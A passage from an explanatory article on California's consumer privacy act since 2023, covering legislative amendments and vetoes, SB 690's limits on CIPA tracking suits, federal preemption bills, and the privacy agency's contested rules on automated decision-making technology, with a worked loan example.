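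From January 1, 2023, workers and business contacts could ask companies to show, correct or delete their data, and could opt out of its sale, according to the law firm Cooley (2022). None of the four other states with broad privacy laws taking effect in 2023 covered these groups' data, Friel and colleagues noted. CalChamber was still asking the Legislature to restore the exemptions permanently in January 2024.

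### Amendments that strengthened the act

Bills to add protection did better. The act lets consumers limit how businesses use "sensitive" personal information, such as health data and precise location. The Legislature added citizenship and immigration status to that category in 2023 with AB 947. In 2024, SB 1223 added neural data, meaning information from measuring the activity of a person's nervous system.

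AB 566, which Newsom signed in 2025, addressed the problem that people had to opt out with each company separately. From 2027, browser makers must offer a setting that automatically sends an opt-out request to the websites a person visits.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, although the California Privacy Protection Agency had co-sponsored it. He wrote that most browsers already had an opt-out setting or let users install one. Consumer Watchdog replied that Chrome, Safari and Edge, which together had nearly 90 percent of the market, offered no universal opt-out.

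In 2026 the Legislature widened the right to delete with SB 923. Consumers could previously ask a business to delete only the data it had collected from them, a limit voters kept when they passed Proposition 24 in 2020. They can now also ask it to delete data it collected about them from other sources, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

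Despite Holober's prediction, no court appears to have struck down any of these amendments. Rosenberg's concern that lawsuits would deter lawmakers is harder to test because nobody can count the bills they decided not to write. But lawmakers have still strengthened the act several years in a row.

### Newsom's veto of AB 1542

Governor Newsom has been a more visible obstacle. He vetoed the 2024 browser bill and AB 1949, which would have required companies to get consent before selling, sharing, disclosing or using minors' data. According to the Office of the Governor's *AB 1949 Veto Message* (2024), the consent would have come from the minor, or from a parent if the child was under 13.

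In 2026 he vetoed AB 1542, a bill by Assemblymember Chris Ward that would have changed the act more sharply by banning the sale and sharing of sensitive personal information. Ward's supporters were worried about government as well as business. The Legislature's analysis of the bill included the argument that public agencies can get around the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches by obtaining people's information from data brokers.

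In its letter *AB 1542* (2026), the Network Advertising Initiative, an advertising trade group, asked Newsom to veto the bill, objecting that companies would be unable to sell or share sensitive data even with a consumer's consent. If the bill had become law, companies could also have argued in court that voters wanted consumers to control their data and that Ward's bill took this choice away from consumers. That argument would probably have failed, because the ban would have protected sensitive data more strongly.

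The Assembly passed the bill 42 to 19 in May, and the Senate passed it 31 to 4 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1542*. Newsom vetoed it on September 27, calling it a "categorical ban" and "a step too far," as quoted in Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

Section 25 did not prevent the governor from vetoing the bill. The clause limits which amendments can become law, but it does not require the Legislature to pass any or the governor to sign them. The act can therefore fall behind other states' laws even if no one weakens it. Consumer Reports' *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data* pointed out that Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia had all banned or heavily restricted the sale of certain sensitive data that year. Maryland and Oregon had acted earlier.

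### A different privacy statute

Three days after the veto, Newsom signed a bill that took away some Californians' right to sue over online tracking. SB 690, by Senator Anna Caballero, amended the California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 wiretapping law that is separate from the CCPA and that Proposition 24 did not reprint.

Plaintiffs in the lawsuits argued that a rule about "pen registers," devices that record the numbers a telephone dials, also covered software that records website visitors' internet addresses. Rijo (2026) reported in *California lawmakers pass SB 690, cutting CIPA tracking lawsuits* that lawsuits under that rule rose from about 600 to nearly 4,000 after February 2025. Some defendants were very small. Ortiz (2026) described in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* a family solar installation company facing a claim of more than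 $35,000.

Large companies also stood to benefit. Ortiz reported that Meta, Amazon, Google and X backed the bill, while the ACLU and the National Consumer Law Center opposed it. Opponents warned that the bill could end major pending cases against technology companies and leave enforcement to an attorney general without enough resources.

Caballero's first draft would have exempted tracking for any "commercial business purpose." The final law is much narrower. According to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), private plaintiffs can no longer sue over conduct on websites and apps under the pen register rule or a related rule on devices that trace incoming calls. The change also applies to pending claims in cases filed within two years before it takes effect. But the conduct remains illegal, the attorney general can still prosecute it, and people can still sue over the recording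 of confidential communications.

SB 690 makes one privacy law harder to enforce, but Section 25(a) does not apply because the bill did not amend the act. A plaintiff might argue under subdivision (d) that SB 690 conflicts with the act because the bill does not further consumer privacy. It is doubtful that subdivision (d) covers laws passed after the 2020 election. Even if it does, the plaintiff would gain little, because the act contains no right to sue over tracking.

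The constitutional rule against indirect amendment is not much more useful to her, because SB 690 does not permit anything the act forbids, and consumers can still opt out of the sale of their data. Companies that cannot get the Legislature to weaken the act can therefore still ask it to weaken related laws. When Newsom signed SB 690, he urged lawmakers to also restrict other website-tracking claims under the wiretapping law, according to Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*.

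### Congress

Section 25 does not bind Congress. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, including laws that a state's voters passed.

The first serious threat came in June 2022, when members of both parties introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in the House. It would have given all Americans privacy rights and preempted most state laws on the same subjects. In an August 15 letter to House leaders, the agency objected that the bill would "significantly weaken the privacy Californians currently enjoy," Friel and colleagues reported. It also rejected the idea that Americans could have national privacy rights only if states gave up stronger ones, calling this a "false choice."

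The bill made an exception for state laws on employees' privacy, so California's workers would still have received the rights they were about to gain if it had passed. Consumers, for whom Mactaggart had written the act, could have lost many of their rights.

The agency's objection had no legal force against Congress, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, echoed California's concerns on September 1. The full House never voted on the bill. In 2024 the leaders of two congressional committees proposed another national law, the American Privacy Rights Act, which would also have overridden much of California's law. The agency opposed it too, and neither chamber voted on it.

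## Voters' intent in the dispute over automated decision-making rules

Section 25 limits the Legislature, not the California Privacy Protection Agency, which writes the regulations that carry out the act. The agency cannot amend the act, and a court can strike down any regulation that exceeds the agency's powers under the act. The usual rule, as stated in a business comment the agency published, is that regulations must be consistent with the statute and may not "vary from or enlarge" its terms.

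Unlike the bills, the agency's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) raised the legal question of how much power voters had given the agency in 2020. ADMT is software that uses personal information to make, or help make, decisions about people. Business groups said the agency was claiming more power than voters had given it, while privacy groups later said it had not used enough of its power.

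### What the act lets the agency do

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules giving consumers a right of access and a right to opt out when a business uses ADMT, a term that includes profiling. An access right lets a person find out how a company used software to make a decision about her, and an opt-out right lets her refuse to have it used. The act does not define ADMT, so it leaves open how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being automated, and much of the later argument was about that question.

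The agency relied on two other powers. Under the first, it must require risk assessments from businesses whose handling of data "presents significant risk to consumers' privacy or security." Consumer Reports (2025) quoted this phrase in defending the agency's "clear statutory authority." The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) also cited the second, a general power to make rules that further the law's purposes.

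That general power helped bring Section 3, the purpose section, into the debate. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's transcript of a March 8, 2024 board meeting, executive director Ashkan Soltani called the act's purpose and intent, protecting consumer privacy, the agency's "guiding light." He acknowledged that the act also calls for attention to innovation and harmony with other laws. Each side could cite a principle in its favor, since C(8) supports compatibility with privacy laws elsewhere when that helps both privacy and compliance, and under C(4) the law should adjust to technological change.

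### How a court read the voters' intent

A month earlier, an appeals court had explained what legal effect such principles have. The case arose because the agency missed its deadline for adopting rules. Proposition 24 required rules in 15 areas by July 1, 2022, and allowed enforcement to start on July 1, 2023. The state's Office of Administrative Law, which reviews regulations, did not approve the first set until March 29, 2023. That set covered 12 areas and left out automated decision-making technology, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits.

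The California Chamber of Commerce sued the next day. It argued that voters had meant to give businesses a year to prepare between final rules and enforcement, and asked for enforcement to be delayed until a year after the agency finished the rules in all 15 areas. On June 30, Judge James Arguelles of the Sacramento Superior Court granted part of the request, delaying enforcement of each rule until a year after it became final.

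The Third District Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge on February 9, 2024, in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court*. The court began with the act's text, which set an enforcement date but no waiting period. It then checked the voter guide and found nothing to explain why the deadline for adopting rules and the enforcement date were a year apart. The gap might have been meant to give businesses time to prepare, or to give a new agency time to hire staff.

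The judges quoted Section 3 and accepted that voters wanted clear guidance for businesses. But they would not use that aim to add a grace period that the drafters had not written. They wrote that statements of purpose can help a court interpret an initiative but "do not confer power, determine rights, or enlarge the scope of the measure."

The Chamber asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision, which CalChamber (2024) said would let the agency disregard "Proposition 24's plain text and intent."

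The appeals court did not consider how far ADMT rules could go, but its reasoning creates problems for both sides of that dispute. Section 3's concern for privacy cannot create a power to regulate software if its concern for business cannot create a grace period. Section 3 can only help a court interpret the powers in the rest of the act. The agency's general power to further the law's purposes is one of those powers, which makes it a firmer basis for the rules, but a court would still read it alongside the narrower wording on access and opt-outs.

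### The first drafts and Mactaggart's objections

The California Privacy Protection Agency's board had been discussing some of the rules since August 2023, according to IAPP's *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process*. The agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023) shows that staff presented a draft of the automated decision-making technology (ADMT) rules that December. Staff revised the draft for the March 2024 meeting.

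The March draft covered technology that processes personal information to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking," as quoted in Consumer Watchdog's *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak?*. Software "substantially facilitated" a decision if its output was a key factor in what a person decided. The main duties applied only to certain uses, chiefly "significant decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A company would have to give notice before using the technology for such a decision, explain its use on request, and let people opt out unless it allowed them to appeal to a human instead.

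Mactaggart, by then one of the agency's five board members, opposed the draft. He said it would cover practically all software, because people routinely look at computer output before making decisions. He made his fullest case at the board's meeting on November 8, 2024 (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2024). He said the wording of the ADMT power came from Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, which concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and he told the board that "that was the intention here."

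Mactaggart also thought the risk assessment rules departed from the act, under which the test is whether an activity threatens privacy or security. The drafts treated the use of ADMT, which he called "just a tool," as a trigger. He said he had deliberately kept specific technologies out of the act's provision on the advice of Soltani, who had helped him draft it as a consultant and now ran the agency. He thought the board was "taking 10 lines in a 60 page bill" and using them to regulate AI, which he considered the Legislature's job.

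In March, board member Lydia de la Torre had said that fellow board member Mactaggart's view of the agency's powers should carry special weight because he "literally wrote the law." Mactaggart answered that he didn't think he was "that special." He was legally right, because the appeals court looked for voters' intent in the text and the voter guide, which don't include a drafter's later recollections.

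The wording of the California statute also weakens Mactaggart's argument from Article 22. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, said she understood that the drafters had explicitly removed "solely" from the statute. The provision voters approved doesn't contain the word, and its absence supports the agency's position at least as strongly as the provision's European origin supports his.

He was more persuasive about the practical effects, citing a restaurant's booking system and a spreadsheet function that a chain might use to set its opening hours. The agency's general counsel, Philip Laird, replied that the rules would not cover some of the examples board members had heard. But Vinhcent Le, the board member who argued hardest for broad rules, agreed that an online hotel booking should not require a risk assessment and that the wording needed narrowing.

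Le argued from a broader idea of privacy, in which using someone's data to make a decision about her can itself be a privacy harm if the data is wrong or the system is biased, even if nobody leaks or sells the data. When Mactaggart complained that lending, housing, education, employment and health care amounted to "the economy," Le replied that these were the areas where Californians most needed stronger rights. Section 3 partly supports him, because principle A(2) calls for consumers to control the "use" of their information as well as its disclosure.

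Le worried that "substantially facilitate" was too weak, because a company could deny that its software had played a substantial part. He preferred to start with a broad text because he expected industry to send most of the comments and explain in detail where the rules went too far. The board voted 3 to 2 in March 2024 to prepare the drafts for formal rulemaking and 4 to 1 in November to begin it, with Mactaggart voting no both times.

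### The Chamber's argument about AI

In *California Privacy Protection Agency*, CalChamber argued that voters had given the agency no general power over AI. It said the act authorizes rules on access and opt-out rights for automated decision-making technology, which is a narrower power than regulating the technology itself. It conceded that the act's list of rulemaking subjects was not exhaustive, but said any further rules had to serve the purposes of the privacy law. It added that if the agency had authority over AI because AI systems contain personal information, the agency would also have authority over the Department of Motor Vehicles because driving records contain personal information.

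That comparison works against a claim of authority to regulate AI as such, but it is weaker against rules that apply when a company runs personal information through software to decide whether to hire someone. The act gives the agency power over that use whether or not anyone calls the software AI.

The Chamber had a stronger argument about advertising. The draft would have let people stop a company from using its own records of their behavior to target ads at them. Proposition 24 had created an opt-out for ads based on tracking people across different companies' websites and apps, but not for this "first-party" kind. Agency lawyers could answer that the agency's power over automated decision-making technology includes profiling, and that the act lets the agency define profiling further. Still, it seems unlikely that voters approved a carefully worded opt-out for one kind of advertising and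 also meant a phrase about automated decisions to authorize a much broader one.

The Chamber had another argument based on cost, because under Section 3 the law should be implemented with attention to its impact on business. The agency itself estimated that the whole package of rules, including the cybersecurity audits, would cost California businesses $3.5 billion in the first full year, though it expected the long-term benefits to be greater.

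### A loan officer under the two definitions

After hearings in January and February 2025, the agency published a narrower text on May 9. The new definition dropped "substantially facilitate" and covered technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a person when a business uses its output without "human involvement." According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments*, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, uses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to make or change the decision.

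Suppose a florist who runs her shop alone applies for a business loan. (Many consumer loans would be a more complicated example because the privacy law exempts data covered by federal laws on credit reports and financial privacy.) The lender's software scores her application at 58 out of 100, and the lender's guideline for approval is 60. A loan officer who understands the score reviews it along with the shop's sales and debts. He could approve the loan, but he turns her down.

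Under the March 2024 draft, the lender used ADMT if the score was a key factor in his decision. The florist would then have been entitled to a notice, an explanation and either an opt-out or a human appeal. Under the final definition, the lender did not use ADMT, so the ADMT rules give her none of these.

| | March 2024 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test for ADMT when a person takes part | The output is a key factor in the person's decision | The person's part falls short of "human involvement" |
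| Officer weighs the score with other records and can override it | Covered | Not covered |
| Officer must reject any score below 60 | Covered | Covered |

The difficult case is an officer who may override the score but almost never does. Critics of the narrower definition told LAist that companies could escape the rules by claiming a tool was only advisory. Under the final test, that claim is not enough, because an officer who glances at the score and clicks "reject" has not considered the other relevant information. But the florist sees only the rejection, so she cannot easily learn whether her officer considered that information. The lender owes her an ADMT explanation only if it used ADMT.

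### Why the agency could narrow its own rules

Section 25 did not stop the agency from making this change. A draft regulation is not law, so narrowing one does not take away any existing right. The agency may also amend or rescind its final regulations, as long as they remain consistent with the act. The board's new definition had much the same effect as a bill excluding human-assisted decisions from the agency's ADMT power, but opponents could have argued that such a bill weakened privacy and violated Section 25.

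The act required the board to adopt rules on access and opt-outs for ADMT, so it could not have dropped the subject. Section 3 also says its principles "shall" guide how the agency implements the act, and a privacy group could argue that the board ignored the goal of strengthening privacy by adopting weaker rules. That case would be hard to win, because the same principle calls for attention to business, and the appeals court had held that such statements do not determine anyone's rights.

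Consumer Watchdog attributed the retreat to Mactaggart's objections and industry opposition. In an April 2025 letter, Governor Newsom had also urged the agency to limit the rules. The agency removed the phrase "artificial intelligence" and the opt-out from first-party advertising. Its revisions also came close to two changes Mactaggart had requested in November. He had asked the agency to drop the opt-out where a person is materially involved in a decision, and to focus on whether someone was denied a service rather than on "access" to it.

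The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Final Statement of Reasons* (2025) recorded no further substantive changes after comments closed on June 2. The board adopted the rules unanimously on July 24, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules* (2025) described them as a pared-down package.

Consumer Watchdog complained that weakening the rules "isn't what Californians voted for," and said the act had given the agency broad authority over automated decision-making technology (ADMT). EPIC (2025) blamed the change on intense lobbying by large technology companies and others. Its litigation director, John Davisson, said the risk assessment rules had been "hollowed out," according to IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*. These groups had a good argument that the agency could have gone further. Showing that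 voters required it to is harder, because the act does not mention software that only assists a human decision.

Some businesses still thought the narrower definitions went too far. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that the definitions were within its authority and furthered the law's "intent and purposes."

The Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. The agency gave businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions until January 1, 2027 to comply with the ADMT requirements. That is more than 15 months after approval, longer than the grace period the Chamber had sought in court. After the 2024 ruling, Foley & Lardner's *California state appeals court restores California Privacy Protection Agency's power* had warned that such rules might become enforceable in much less than a year.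 As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether the ADMT rules exceed the agency's power.

### Bills on automated decisions

While the agency was finishing its rules, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed SB 7, which would have amended the Labor Code to limit employers' use of automated systems, including a ban on relying solely on software to fire or discipline a worker. The Legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. He objected to notice requirements that would have applied to even innocuous tools, and wanted to see how well the agency's new regulations worked before adding another law.

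AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered a wider range of decisions, including housing, lending and health care, and would have added its requirements to the Business and Professions Code. It passed the Assembly in June 2025, but Bauer-Kahan postponed it that September without a final Senate vote.

Neither bill proposed to amend the act, so neither had to pass Section 25's purpose test. Newsom did not mention the clause in his veto message, and there is no evidence that the clause affected either bill's outcome.
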